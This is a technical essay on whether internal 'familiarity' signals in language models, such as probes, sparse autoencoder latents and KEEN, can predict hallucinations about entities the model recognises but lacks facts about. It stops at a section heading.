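# When a language model recognises a name but lacks the fact: what familiarity signals miss in predicting hallucination

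## What does it mean to recognise a name without knowing the fact?

A large language model is a program trained to continue text, and it can produce false statements, called hallucinations, as fluently as true ones. Many hallucinations concern people, places and works that rarely appear in the training text. The model's internal activity differs between names that were common in training and names that were rare, which provides a fairly reliable warning of these errors. The warning fails when the name is very familiar but the model lacks the particular fact in question.

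Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, asked four models of the Polish Bielik family to say in one sentence who the Polish footballer Robert Lewandowski is, and did the same for 41 other famous athletes. The small models mostly failed by identifying the athlete correctly but adding an invented achievement, such as a world championship that Lewandowski never won. Such a sentence is right about his sport and wrong about his titles. Both claims concern the same name, so a measure of how well the model recognises "Robert Lewandowski" cannot distinguish the true claim from the false one.

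### Four combinations

The entity is the thing a question names. The relation is the kind of fact the question asks for, such as place of birth, and the attribute is its value, which for Lewandowski is Warsaw. A familiarity signal is a number, computed from the model's internal activity, that is high for entities the model recognises and low for the rest. A low signal is a warning that the model's answer may be false. The model may or may not recognise the entity, and may or may not know the fact, which gives four cases.

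| | The model knows the fact | The model lacks the fact |
|---|---|---|
| **It recognises the entity** | Lewandowski's sport. No warning, and none needed. | Lewandowski's titles, for a small model. No warning, though one is needed. |
| **It does not recognise the entity** | The nationality of an obscure athlete with a Polish name. A warning, which may be a false alarm. | The sport of an obscure athlete. A warning, rightly. |

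Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, give an example of the bottom right cell. They asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, and it replied that it had no definitive record of him. When they had it continue the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it completed the sentence with "pickleball". A low familiarity score correctly signals a risk of hallucination here.

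The bottom left cell is harder to interpret because a name can hint at the answer. A Polish surname makes Poland a good guess whether or not the model has any information about the person. *FAITH* (2026) sorts model outputs by whether the model has the knowledge and what it then does, with a separate category for "unknown but answered correctly". The warning was justified if the model only guessed the right answer, but was a false alarm if the model had the fact. A familiarity signal is therefore right in at most three of the four cases.

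It is wrong in the top right cell. A false answer there is a known-entity error, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku credited the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with a famous paper he did not write. Brzezinka's counts suggest how many names can fall in this cell in a small model. All four Bielik models carried a signal that separated famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly. Yet even under a lenient rubric that allowed omissions and answers cut short, the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, gave five acceptable answers out of five for only 6 of the 42 famous athletes. The largest, with 11 billion, did so for 33.

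Much larger models still recognise some names without knowing the fact, though it is harder to tell how often this happens. Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, gave three current commercial models the names of 995 people with heavily viewed Wikipedia pages. When asked whether they recognised each person, the models answered yes for 93 to 99% of them. For the people they recognised, the models' answers matched the public database Wikidata on occupation in 91 to 93% of cases and on country of residence in 87 to 88%. Some of the mismatches on country are disputable, since citizenship, birthplace and residence often differ for people with international careers. A yes answer is also weaker evidence of recognition than a reading of the model's internal activity.

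The two rows of the table are the ends of a scale. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026), a follow-up on twelve models, compared familiarity scores with Wikipedia page views for 1,200 real Polish entities. In the models adapted to Polish, the score tended to rise with popularity, with rank correlations of 0.28 to 0.57 (1 would mean the same order throughout). In the Gemma-4 and Qwen3 models, the correlation never exceeded 0.11. Calling an entity "recognised" requires choosing a cut-off on this scale. Moving the cut-off can change a case's row in the table but not its column.

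### What the model has read when it reaches the end of a name

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The athletes' names in Brzezinka's first study were each two to eight tokens long in the smaller Bielik models. Every token passes through a stack of layers (50 in the largest Bielik model). After each layer, the token has a hidden state, a list of numbers (4,096 in that model) that holds what the model has computed at that position so far. The hidden state is also called the residual stream, because each layer adds its result to the existing numbers instead of replacing them. Within a layer, attention moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron processes the information at each position separately.

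In these models, a token can draw only on the tokens before it, because the model learns by predicting the next token and looking ahead would give away the answer. The prompts "Robert Lewandowski was born in" and "Robert Lewandowski made his league debut for" are identical up to the end of the name, so the hidden states at the final entity token, the last piece of "Lewandowski", are also identical in every layer. Any signal computed from those states gives both prompts the same score, even if the model can complete the first prompt correctly but not the second.

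Word order can reduce this limitation slightly. The question "In which city was Robert Lewandowski born?" puts part of the relation before the name, so the hidden state at the name may carry some trace of it, although the decisive word "born" comes later.

At the last prompt token, just before the answer begins, the model has read the whole question, so a signal taken there can in principle depend on the relation. Whether it does depends on what it was built to separate. Brzezinka took the headline measurements at this position but still measured familiarity, because the comparison was between famous and invented names under one fixed form of question. Reading later in the prompt is necessary to distinguish between questions, but not sufficient.

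### Probes, latents and how to score them

The most common tool for reading a hidden state is a probe, a small classifier trained on labelled examples. A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state h by a learned weight, sums the products and adds a constant to give a score, s = w · h + b. If the probe was trained to detect famous names, for example, a high score means the name is probably famous.

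A second instrument is the sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rewrite hidden states as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary: h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b, where nearly all the coefficients a are zero for any given token. Each dictionary entry is called a latent, and it is active when its coefficient is above zero. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) searched the dictionaries of Google's Gemma 2 models at the final entity token. They found some latents that are active almost only on names the model can recall facts about, and others that are active almost only on names it cannot. The same latents made this distinction for basketball players, films, cities and songs.

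The usual measure of such a signal is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Here, it is the probability that the signal ranks a randomly chosen famous athlete above a randomly chosen invented one, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Brzezinka's probes scored 0.99 to 1.00 on this contrast.

An AUROC measures only how well a score separates the two groups being compared. When Brzezinka took the 42 famous athletes alone and tried to separate those with five acceptable answers from those with at least one bad answer, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.68 to 0.93 across four models. In two of them, it did worse than the same procedure run on shuffled labels. The highest AUROC came from the largest model, where only nine athletes had a bad answer, and Brzezinka treats it as suggestive at most. Each athlete had only one question, so the experiment did not test whether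 the probe could tell apart two questions about the same athlete.

A signal is also different from what the model does with it. Abstention means that the model declines to answer or says it does not know. The Bielik models gave 2,520 sampled answers about athletes, two thirds of them about obscure or invented athletes. Brzezinka found two refusals and one hedge among all 2,520. The prompts asked for a one-sentence answer, which may have discouraged refusals but did not rule them out. Given the same prompts, Gemma-4-12B refused in all five samples for 24 of the 42 invented athletes, 28 of the 42 obscure ones and 7 of the 42 famous ones.

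In the follow-up study, Brzezinka altered Gemma's hidden states by adding a multiple of a "familiarity direction" at a single layer. Shifting the states one way raised the refusal rate on well-known entities from 24% to 100%, and shifting them the other way lowered the rate on unknown entities from 73% to zero. So familiarity can drive abstention in a model tuned to abstain. But a model that abstained exactly when familiarity was low would still answer questions about Lewandowski's titles, because his name is familiar.

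### When does a model know a fact?

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) gives a testable definition of knowing a fact, based entirely on a model's behaviour. The model answers each question eight times, with random sampling switched on so that the answers can vary. The question's grade is the share of correct answers among those that are clearly correct or incorrect, g = c / (c + i). The model counts as knowing the fact if the grade exceeds one half on each of four questions about it. Two of the questions run from subject to object, in different wordings, such as where Oasis played their first gig. The other two run in reverse, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

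Reverse questions ask for the entity, so they don't apply when the question already names it. Without them, the definition is that a model knows an attribute of an entity if, for each of several wordings of the question, more than half of its repeated answers are correct.

A model that lacks a fact in this sense may still have some trace of it. Calderon and colleagues also gave each model the original Wikipedia passage up to the point where the answer appears and tested whether it could supply the answer. GPT-5 and the Gemini-3 models did so for 95 to 98% of the 2,150 facts, but they failed to recall 25 to 33% of the facts when they had to answer without first generating intermediate reasoning. With such reasoning, models recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that they had stored but could not produce directly. Whether a model knows a fact therefore depends partly on how it is run. A known-entity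 error may occur because the model cannot recall a fact it has stored or because it has not stored the fact.

One correct answer is weak evidence that a model knows a fact, so repeated testing matters. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) graded facts by how often Google's PaLM 2-S model got them right. They used ten different prompts per question and, for each prompt, collected the model's most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled ones. When asked what kind of work Scott McGrew does, the model gave answers that included film director, actor and musician, as well as the correct one, journalist. The researchers classified this fact as "WeaklyKnown", reasoning that a model that sometimes gives the right answer must have some association with the fact.

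That reading is generous when a question has few plausible answers. If a blind guess is right only 2% of the time, the chance of at least one correct answer in 160 independent samples is 1 − 0.98¹⁶⁰, or about 96%. A majority rule almost eliminates such luck, because the same guesser would need at least five correct answers out of eight for every rewording of the question.

Checking that a model gives the same correct answer every time, under any wording, does not rule out an educated guess. A model that infers "Poland" from a Polish surname will pass this test without having any information about the person. Calderon and colleagues address this by choosing facts that are hard to guess from context. Nationality, gender and language are poor test cases because a model can guess them from a name. Wang and Song found that all three of their models frequently assigned a gender to invented people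 based on the name alone.

### Errors of a different kind

A false biography of "Roman Lewandowicz", a name in the style of those Brzezinka invented, is a hallucination but not a known-entity error. There is no such athlete for the model to recognise, and no true attribute for it to miss. Researchers can use such names as a contrast when building a familiarity signal. The errors these names provoke have their own pattern. *PhantomBench* (2026), a test built from non-existent terms and entities, found that models often answer that a thing does not exist when asked whether it does, then describe it when a question assumes it exists.

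Errors about names that merely sound familiar are not known-entity errors either, because a known-entity error requires a real entity that the model has identified correctly. Even a perfect measure of recognition would give no warning of a known-entity error, whereas a better familiarity signal could in principle correct mistaken recognition. In Wang and Song's study, the models responded that they recognised a specific person for 5 to 20% of made-up control names, depending on the model. Ferrando and colleagues show a signal that does detect altered names. The latent for unknown entities is active on "Michael Joordan" and on the film title "20 Angry Men", both of which differ only slightly from famous names.

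## How are familiarity signals built, and what do their labels leave out?

To build a familiarity signal, researchers run a model on many names, record the hidden states and label each name, for example as "known" or "unknown". They then look for a pattern in the hidden states that separates the labels. This procedure doesn't favour signals that are more specific than the labels. If "Robert Lewandowski" has a single label, a signal that treats his sport and his titles alike will fit that label as well as one that distinguishes them.

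### Turning answers into labels

Ferrando and colleagues took their names from Wikidata: 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs. For each type of entity, they collected a fixed set of attributes:

- **Players:** birthplace, birth date and teams
- **Films:** director, screenwriter, release date, genre, duration and cast
- **Cities:** country, population, elevation and coordinates
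- **Songs:** artist, album, publication year and genre

The researchers turned each attribute into a sentence for the model to complete, such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They tested the versions of Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters, then repeated the work on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They graded the completions with fuzzy string matching, which accepts an answer spelled nearly like the recorded one.

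An entity counts as "known" if the model gets at least two of its attributes right, and as "unknown" if the model gets all of them wrong. The researchers discarded entities with exactly one right answer. The table below applies the rule to six invented films.

| | Director | Screenwriter | Release date | Genre | Duration | Cast | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film A | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | known |
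| Film B | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | known |
| Film C | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | known |
| Film D | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | discarded |
| Film E | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | discarded |
| Film F | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | unknown |

Films A, B and C are labelled "known", but the model gave wrong answers to 8 of the 18 questions about them. A signal that reproduced the labels perfectly would flag only Film F, so it would miss 8 of the 14 wrong answers about the films that remain in the data. Films D and E, which account for ten more wrong answers, are removed before the signal is tested.

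Films C and D differ only in genre. Many films are dramas, so a model can often guess the genre correctly, and here a correct guess would move a film from the discarded group to the "known" class. The rule also treats Films D and E alike, although naming a director is much better evidence of knowledge than naming a genre.

The label means different things for different types of entity, because it always requires at least two right answers while the number of attributes varies. When Wikidata lists all the attributes, the model has answered at least two of three questions correctly for a "known" player, but possibly only two of six for a "known" film. For cities, three of the four attributes are numbers. If a model places a city in the right country but gets its population, elevation and coordinates wrong, it has only one right answer and the city is excluded. The model may still know the city's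 river, university and football club.

Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge two kinds of error in their labels. A model may correctly guess some attributes of an entity it does not know, or fail to recall the listed attributes of one it does know. They wanted a reasonable contrast between two groups of entities rather than a perfect classification of each one, and the rule serves that purpose well enough. The wrong answers about Film A are a separate problem, because even with perfect grading and no lucky guesses, the film would still be labelled "known" and the model would still get its duration wrong.

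Some of the prompts put the relation before the name. The labelling diagram in the conference version of the paper shows the prompts "The place of birth of the player Michael Jordan is" and "The year of birth of the player Michael Jordan is". Ferrando and colleagues use the answers to such prompts to give Jordan one label, so the label is the same for both prompts even if the hidden state at "Jordan" carries a trace of the relation.

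### Choosing one latent out of many

With the labels in place, the next step is to find a latent that matches them. The latents themselves exist before any labelling. Google had already published Gemma Scope, a collection of sparse autoencoders for every layer of the Gemma 2 models. During training, a sparse autoencoder minimises a sum of two terms:

‖x − SAE(x)‖² + λ · (number of active latents)

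The first term is the error in reconstructing the hidden state x. The second, weighted by λ, penalises using many latents at once. Neither term uses the knowledge labels, so researchers use them only to choose among latents that the autoencoder has already learned. This is an advantage over a probe, which researchers fit directly to the labels, including their noise.

Ferrando and colleagues put half of the entities in a training set, a tenth in a validation set and the rest in a test set. For each latent in each layer, they then computed the share of known entities on which it is active at the final entity token, f(known), and the same share for unknown entities, f(unknown). The separation score is the difference:

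s(known) = f(known) − f(unknown)

A latent that is active on 70% of known entities and 10% of unknown ones has a separation score of 0.60, the difference between the two rates. For latents that detect unknown entities, the rate on known entities is subtracted from the rate on unknown ones. The score depends only on whether a latent is active, not how strongly. For an on-or-off signal, a separation score of s corresponds to an AUROC of (1 + s)/2, so a score of 0.60 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.80.

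A latent can score well on players and badly on songs. To find a more general one, the researchers chose the latent whose lowest score across the four entity types was highest. For example, a latent that scores between 0.5 and 0.6 on all four types would be chosen over one that scores 0.9 on players, 0.8 on films, 0.7 on songs and 0.2 on cities. They had already excluded any latent that was active on more than 2% of random tokens from a large text collection, since such a latent would respond to much more than names.

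This choice favours general latents and works against those tied to a single relation, even if the autoencoder contains some. For example, a latent that is active only when the model has a player's birthplace would not activate on songs or films, so its worst score would be close to zero and the procedure would reject it.

The scores rise through the early layers of Gemma 2 2B, peak around layer 9 of 26 and then level off. The most general latents also appear in the middle layers, and Ferrando and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B. Information about which entity a name refers to seems to be available somewhat earlier. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) reports that a linear probe identified entities best about a fifth of the way through the network, in layers 6 to 8 of Llama 2 7B. Models plausibly identify an entity before they recognise it, though the two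 results come from different models and measures.

### Do the latents track knowledge?

The researchers checked their choice on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The results go in the expected direction, but they also show how rough a single latent is.

| Share of the new songs on which | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| the unknown-entity latent is active | 53% | 55% | 76% |
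| the known-entity latent is active | 6% | 22% | 13% |

In the smaller Gemma model, at least 41% of the songs activated neither latent. An inactive unknown-entity latent is therefore poor evidence that the model knows the song. Some of these cases may have occurred because a new song can share its title with an older song or an ordinary phrase, and Ferrando and colleagues concede that the titles may overlap with the training data.

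They also considered whether a "known" latent might just respond to predictable tokens, since the words of a famous film title are easier to predict from one another than those of an obscure one. To test this, they compared the latents' activity on ordinary web text with the probability the model had given each token in advance. The correlations were all below 0.07, and they concluded that predictability alone cannot explain the latents.

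That conclusion is probably right, but the correlations are weaker evidence than they look. The known-entity latent in Gemma 2 2B is active on only 0.6% of tokens. If we treat it as either on or off, its correlation with predictability would be about 0.08 even if the tokens it responds to were a full standard deviation more predictable than average. The observed correlation was 0.067, so the latent and predictability could still be considerably linked. The model's unknown-entity latent had a correlation of almost exactly zero, so this objection is weaker for that latent.

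Intervention gives better evidence that the latents matter, since strengthening the unknown-entity latent makes the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refuse almost every question about unknown entities. The same paper also looked for latents that separate right answers from wrong ones at a position after the question, which is a different target from the entity labels.

### KEEN: predicting average accuracy

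A label with two values hides the difference between Film A, with five right answers, and Film C, with two. Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, kept this difference. Their method, KEEN (short for "Knowledge Estimation of Entities"), predicts the share of questions about an entity that a model will answer correctly. For an entity s with n questions, the target is:

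y(s) = (1/n) · Σ 1[âᵢ = aᵢ]

Here âᵢ is the model's answer to question i and aᵢ is the correct answer. The bracketed term is 1 when the two match and 0 otherwise. For example, the open model Pythia 12B answered 8 of 12 questions about George Washington correctly, so his target for that model is 0.67.

Gottesman and Geva gave the model the text "This document describes" followed by the name. They recorded the hidden states at the last token of the name in three neighbouring layers, about three quarters of the way through the network. They rescaled each component across entities to lie between 0 and 1, then averaged the three layers into one vector z. The probe is f(z) = σ(θ · z), where θ is a list of learned weights and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared difference between f(z) and y(s). The prompt contains no question,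 so the probe has no access to the relation.

The data covered 3,472 entities from PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity, with about five questions per entity. The questions spanned 42 relations, from genre and director to religion and record label. A question counted as correctly answered if the model's response to at least one wording of it contained an accepted form of the right answer. This rule credits lucky guesses more readily than the majority rule of Calderon and colleagues. Some labels may also be wrong, because the paper's template for place of death, which applies to 343 entities, asks where the person was born. If the error is not just a misprint in the list of templates, correct answers to those questions may have been marked wrong.

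The correlation between predicted and actual accuracy on entities the probe had not seen in training ranged from 0.58 to 0.68 across six models, from GPT-2 XL to Llama 2 13B and Vicuna 13B. Wikipedia page views correlated with accuracy at only 0.25 to 0.32, so the hidden states carried information about the model's knowledge that page views did not. These models are now several generations old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest, but the advantage over popularity is more likely to last.

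A correlation of 0.58 to 0.68 means that the predictions account for about a third to just under half of the variation in accuracy between entities. Some of the remaining variation is noise in the target. If a model has an even chance of answering each question correctly, its measured accuracy over five independent questions has a standard error of 0.22. The mix of questions also varies. The list has genre questions for 1,979 entities but editor questions for only 12, so two entities can get different targets because one got easier questions.

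A variant of KEEN gives a hint of what the probe relies on. Gottesman and Geva converted the hidden states into scores for each word in the model's vocabulary and looked for the words that most influenced the prediction. For Pythia 12B, words such as "Senator" and "Players" raised the predicted accuracy, while number strings and word fragments lowered it. They interpret this as showing clusters and holes in the model's knowledge. It also suggests a less impressive explanation, that the probe partly detects what type of thing an entity is and predicts the typical accuracy for that type. Both explanations fit the correlations, and either would help to predict mean accuracy.

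### When accuracy changes and the score does not

Gottesman and Geva also tested whether the KEEN score follows changes in what a model knows. For each of 20 entities, they trained a separate copy of Llama 2 7B further on Wikipedia paragraphs about that entity. On average, the model's accuracy on these entities rose by 0.16 and the KEEN score rose by 0.18, although they had fitted the probe before the extra training.

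The same training made the model worse at questions about other entities, but their scores barely changed. For 85 entities that the researchers picked because they showed this pattern, average accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.24, while the average score rose from 0.46 to 0.49. When the researchers copied the name's hidden states from a middle layer to the second-to-last layer, skipping the layers between, accuracy returned almost to its original level. The information was still there in the name's hidden states, but the later layers had stopped turning it into answers.

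KEEN's score had not fallen, even though the model was now wrong about three times in four. The score still measured stored knowledge well, since the knowledge was still there, but it failed to warn of wrong answers. This shows that a score taken at the name can miss whatever goes wrong afterwards. The researchers selected the 85 entities for the mismatch, so the test does not show how common such failures are.

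Gottesman and Geva acknowledge a more basic limit, which is that a KEEN score does not identify the facts a model lacks. A score might indicate that the model will be 55% truthful about Napoleon, but not that it is unable to name the military academy he attended. For future work, they suggest predicting knowledge of particular aspects of an entity, such as Napoleon's military career.

### Real names and invented names

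The easiest labels to make require no answers from the model. A researcher lists famous names, invents plausible ones and trains a probe to tell the two groups apart. Brzezinka did this in the first Bielik study and assumed that the models had seen the famous names often in training.

That presumption is about exposure, and it can hold even when the model answers poorly. Under the stricter of two grading schemes, the smallest Bielik model answered correctly in all five attempts for none of the 42 famous athletes, and the largest did so for 19. The length limit cut off some of the failed answers, so the strict counts are too harsh. Still, the probe's near-perfect scores are based on labels that mark all 42 athletes as "known" for every model.

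The follow-up study shows the same gap in a larger and more recent set of names. Brzezinka trained the probe to separate invented names from the most-viewed 30% of real ones, and had an AI model judge five sampled answers about each real name. For the most-viewed 10%, the judge accepted 68% of answers from the largest Bielik model but only 16% from Qwen3-14B. Yet Qwen3's hidden states also separated real names from invented ones, so a probe can succeed at this task even when the model gives mostly wrong answers about the most popular names.

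Invented names may also differ from real ones in ways that have nothing to do with knowledge, such as length. In the first study, token count alone separated famous athletes from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.68 in the smaller models. Brzezinka matched the new list more carefully, which brought this figure close to chance. The signals in the first study also separated famous names from obscure real ones with an AUROC of 0.96 or more, so the spelling of the invented names cannot fully explain the results.

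Rare word fragments are harder to rule out. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) measures the contrast between real and fake entities in six ways, including a linear probe, a single neuron and a Gemma Scope latent that is active on unrecognised names. Another is the size of the vector that represents the name's token before the first layer, which is smaller for unknown entities. At that point, the model has not yet combined the pieces of the name or looked anything up. Some of the contrast is therefore present before the model can recognise the name, and a probe that only has to separate real from fake entities can use it.

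Some methods have no learned weights. Brzezinka also measured how strongly a layer's activity is concentrated in a few neurons, and this separated famous from invented names with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00. The method still depends on labels, because Brzezinka used the contrast between famous and invented names to pick the best layer.

### What each target can reveal about one fact

The next table returns to the invented films and shows what each training target records about them.

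| | Real or invented name | Known or unknown entity | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film A, 5 of 6 right | real | known | 0.83 |
| Film B, 3 of 6 right | real | known | 0.50 |
| Film C, 2 of 6 right | real | known | 0.33 |
| Film D, 1 of 6 right | real | discarded | 0.17 |
| Film F, none right | real | unknown | 0.00 |
| A title that no film has | invented | not in the data | not in the data |

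Labelling names as real or invented gives information about a single fact only when the name is invented, because a question about a non-existent film's director has no correct answer. For real films, the label is the same in rows one to five. A probe trained on this label may still help to predict errors, because models tend to know more about names they have seen often. Brzezinka found that the familiarity score retained some power to predict errors in Bielik-11B and Qwen3-14B after accounting for page views and entity type. This by-product is useful, but it concerns differences between entities.

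The label "unknown" is more informative about individual facts than "known". It means that the model got every tested attribute wrong, whereas "known" means only that it got at least two right, without specifying which. A warning based on these labels can therefore be well founded, but the absence of a warning is little evidence that the model can answer a particular question.

Mean accuracy comes closest to a probability. For Film B, 0.50 is the chance that the model correctly answers a question picked at random from the six. But the mean doesn't show whether the model will answer a particular question correctly, because three right answers out of six can occur in 20 combinations, all with the same mean. The mean determines whether each answer is right only when it is 0 or 1, and a film that the model knows in part always has a mean between the two.

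Ferrando et al. and Gottesman and Geva both graded the model's answers separately for each attribute, as in the ticks and crosses of the first film table, and then reduced each entity's row of grades to a single value.

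## Why does one score per entity fail to separate questions about that entity?

A familiarity signal read at the final entity token gives the same score to the earlier prompts about Lewandowski's birthplace and his league debut, even if the model knows only one of the answers, and more training data or a better probe cannot change that.

### The reading-order argument

The hidden state at position i after layer ℓ is a sum of three parts:

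h(ℓ, i) = h(ℓ−1, i) + a(ℓ, i) + m(ℓ, i)

The first term is the state after the previous layer, a is what attention adds, and m is what the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) adds. Only attention uses information from other positions, and only from earlier ones. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) write this restriction as a mask that adds minus infinity to the attention score of every later position, so those positions get a weight of exactly zero when the model turns scores into weights.

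Before the first layer, a token's state depends only on the token and its position, so two prompts that are identical up to the end of the name start with the same states up to that point. Each layer's attention and MLP then receive identical inputs and produce identical outputs for those tokens, so their states match in every layer, whatever words follow the name.

Any score computed from these states must match too, whether it comes from a linear probe, a sparse autoencoder latent or a large network that reads every layer at once. The within-entity AUROC compares the score on right and wrong answers about a single entity, and a tie counts as half:

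within-entity AUROC = P(right answer scores higher) + ½ · P(tie) = 0 + ½ = 0.5

When every question about an entity gets the same score, the score separates the questions the model gets right from those it gets wrong at exactly chance level. Entities with only right or only wrong answers are left out of this comparison because they have no pairs of right and wrong answers to compare.

### When the relation comes first

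*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) distinguishes entity-first prompts, such as "Albert Einstein was born in", from relation-first prompts, such as "The birthplace of Albert Einstein is". In the relation-first prompt, attention can carry information from "birthplace" into the hidden state at "Einstein". That state can then differ from the one in "The employer of Albert Einstein is", so a score computed from it can have a within-entity AUROC other than 0.5.

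Many ordinary questions fall between these two types. Ferrando and colleagues used the question "When was the player LeBron James born?", where "When" is the only word before the name that hints at the relation. "When was the player LeBron James drafted?" is identical up through the name, so it would get the same score.

The training labels for a familiarity signal do not vary with the relation, so training does little to make the score depend on it, even when the relation comes before the entity's name. If the score does vary with the relation, it may only reflect how hard questions about each relation tend to be. For example, a score that is higher after "the genre of" than after "the running time of" could rank questions about a film better than chance without any information about that film.

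Studies of recall give indirect evidence on how much word order matters. Geva and colleagues found that information moved from the name to the last prompt token in the same range of layers whether the name or the relation came first. Blocking attention to the relation words had a larger effect when they came first, but the researchers attribute this to GPT-like models generally depending on the first token of any prompt. *Locating and Extracting Relational Concepts in Large Language Models* (2024) also tested relation-first templates. The relation still affected the last token earlier than the entity did, but the gap was less clear than with entity-first prompts.

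*Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) found that, in four models, information about the relation began to control the output at the last token 10 to 16 tested layers before information about the entity did. The entity information was available at the name in early layers, but it began to control the output only after the model had moved it to the last token. This suggests that the model mostly combines the relation and the entity at the last token, which comes after the position where familiarity signals are read.

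### The best possible entity score

Consider a signal that depends only on the entity but is otherwise perfect. Let Y be 1 if the model answers a question correctly and 0 if not, let m be the model's mean accuracy on questions about that entity, and let s be any score that is the same for all of them. The average squared error of the score is:

E[(Y − s)²] = E[(Y − m)²] + E[(m − s)²]

The cross term is zero because Y − m averages to zero within each entity. The first term does not contain s, so the best choice is s = m, which makes the second term zero. If each entity has the same number of questions, ranking entities by m also gives the highest AUROC an entity-only score can reach, because placing a less accurate entity above a more accurate one always misorders more pairs of answers than it orders correctly.

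Gottesman and Geva trained their probe, KEEN, to predict m, which is the best entity-only score. A better probe could predict m more accurately, but it could not reduce the first term.

The variance of correctness divides in the same way:

Var(Y) = Var(m) + E[m(1 − m)]

The between-entity part, Var(m), comes from differences in mean accuracy m between entities. The within-entity part, E[m(1 − m)], comes from the mix of right and wrong answers about each entity. It is zero only if, for each entity, the model answers either all or none of the questions correctly.

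Gottesman and Geva give an example from a biography of George Washington generated by Pythia 12B. Wikipedia supported 74% of its 35 claims, including that he was the first president of the United States, but not that he was educated at the College of William and Mary. The best single score for all 35 claims is 0.74. The variance within this biography is 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.19, not far below the maximum of 0.25.

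### A worked example

A hypothetical test asks a model ten questions about each of 100 famous entities and 100 obscure ones. The model knows seven of the ten facts about each famous entity and one of the ten about each obscure entity. It answers every question and is right only when it knows the fact.

| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 famous entities | 700 | 300 |
| 100 obscure entities | 100 | 900 |
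| **All** | **800** | **1,200** |

Overall accuracy is 0.4, so the total variance is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The two groups have mean accuracies of 0.7 and 0.1, each 0.3 from the overall mean, so the between-entity variance is 0.3² = 0.09. The within-entity variance is the average of 0.7 × 0.3 and 0.1 × 0.9, which is 0.15. A perfect entity signal therefore explains 0.09 of the 0.24, or 37.5% of the variance.

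The pooled AUROC compares every right answer with every wrong one, regardless of entity, which gives 800 × 1,200 = 960,000 pairs. A perfect entity signal scores all famous entities 0.7 and all obscure ones 0.1. It orders 630,000 pairs correctly (a right answer about a famous entity against a wrong answer about an obscure one) and 30,000 incorrectly. The other 300,000 are ties, each counted as half, so the pooled AUROC is (630,000 + 150,000) / 960,000 = 0.81.

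This signal is useful for obscure names. If the system warns about every obscure entity, it catches 900 of the 1,200 errors and raises 100 false alarms. It misses the other 300 errors, which all concern famous names. To catch those with this signal, the system would have to warn about all 2,000 questions, including the 800 that the model answers correctly.

KEEN's correlations of 0.58 to 0.68 are with each entity's mean accuracy, not with the correctness of individual answers. In the example above, even a signal that predicted mean accuracy perfectly would correlate at only √(0.09 / 0.24) = 0.61 with the correctness of individual answers. A probe that correlates at 0.6 with mean accuracy would correlate at 0.6 × 0.61, or about 0.37.

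### Why a pooled score hides the failure

Only 3,000 of the 960,000 pairs, or 0.3%, compare two questions about the same entity. If a new signal ordered all of these correctly and left the other pairs unchanged, the within-entity AUROC would rise from 0.5 to 1, but the pooled AUROC would rise by less than 0.002. A researcher who looked only at the pooled figure would probably dismiss this as noise.

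The pooled figure also depends heavily on which entities are in the test. In the next table, only the mix of entities changes, while the signal and the model's accuracy on each type of entity stay the same. As before, the system warns about every entity that is not famous.

| Entities in the test | Pooled AUROC | Wrong answers | Missed errors | Within-entity AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 famous, 100 obscure | 0.81 | 1,200 | 300 (25%) | 0.5 |
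| 100 famous, 100 invented | 0.88 | 1,300 | 300 (23%) | 0.5 |
| 900 famous, 100 obscure | 0.62 | 3,600 | 2,700 (75%) | 0.5 |
| 100 famous | 0.50 | 300 | 300 (100%) | 0.5 |

Replacing the obscure names with invented ones, about which no answer can be right, raises the pooled AUROC to 0.88, but the signal catches no more errors about famous names. If users mostly ask about famous entities, as in the third row, the same signal misses three quarters of the errors. A pooled AUROC from a test with many obscure or invented names therefore poorly predicts how the signal will perform on questions about famous ones.

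### A limit of the score or of the hidden state?

The calculations above apply to any signal that gives each entity one number. But the hidden state it is computed from has 4,096 to 5,120 components in most of the models that Gottesman and Geva tested. The state at the end of "Robert Lewandowski" cannot show which question will follow, but it could contain separate information about his birthplace, his first club and his titles.

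A system that has the whole question could use a different readout for each relation r:

s(r) = w(r) · h + b(r)

The hidden state h is the same for both Lewandowski prompts, but the weights w(r) differ, so the scores can differ too. The system takes the relation from the text of the question rather than from the hidden state at the name, so this is consistent with the reading-order argument. The system can work only if h contains information about which of the entity's attributes the model has stored.

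### Attributes gather at the end of the name

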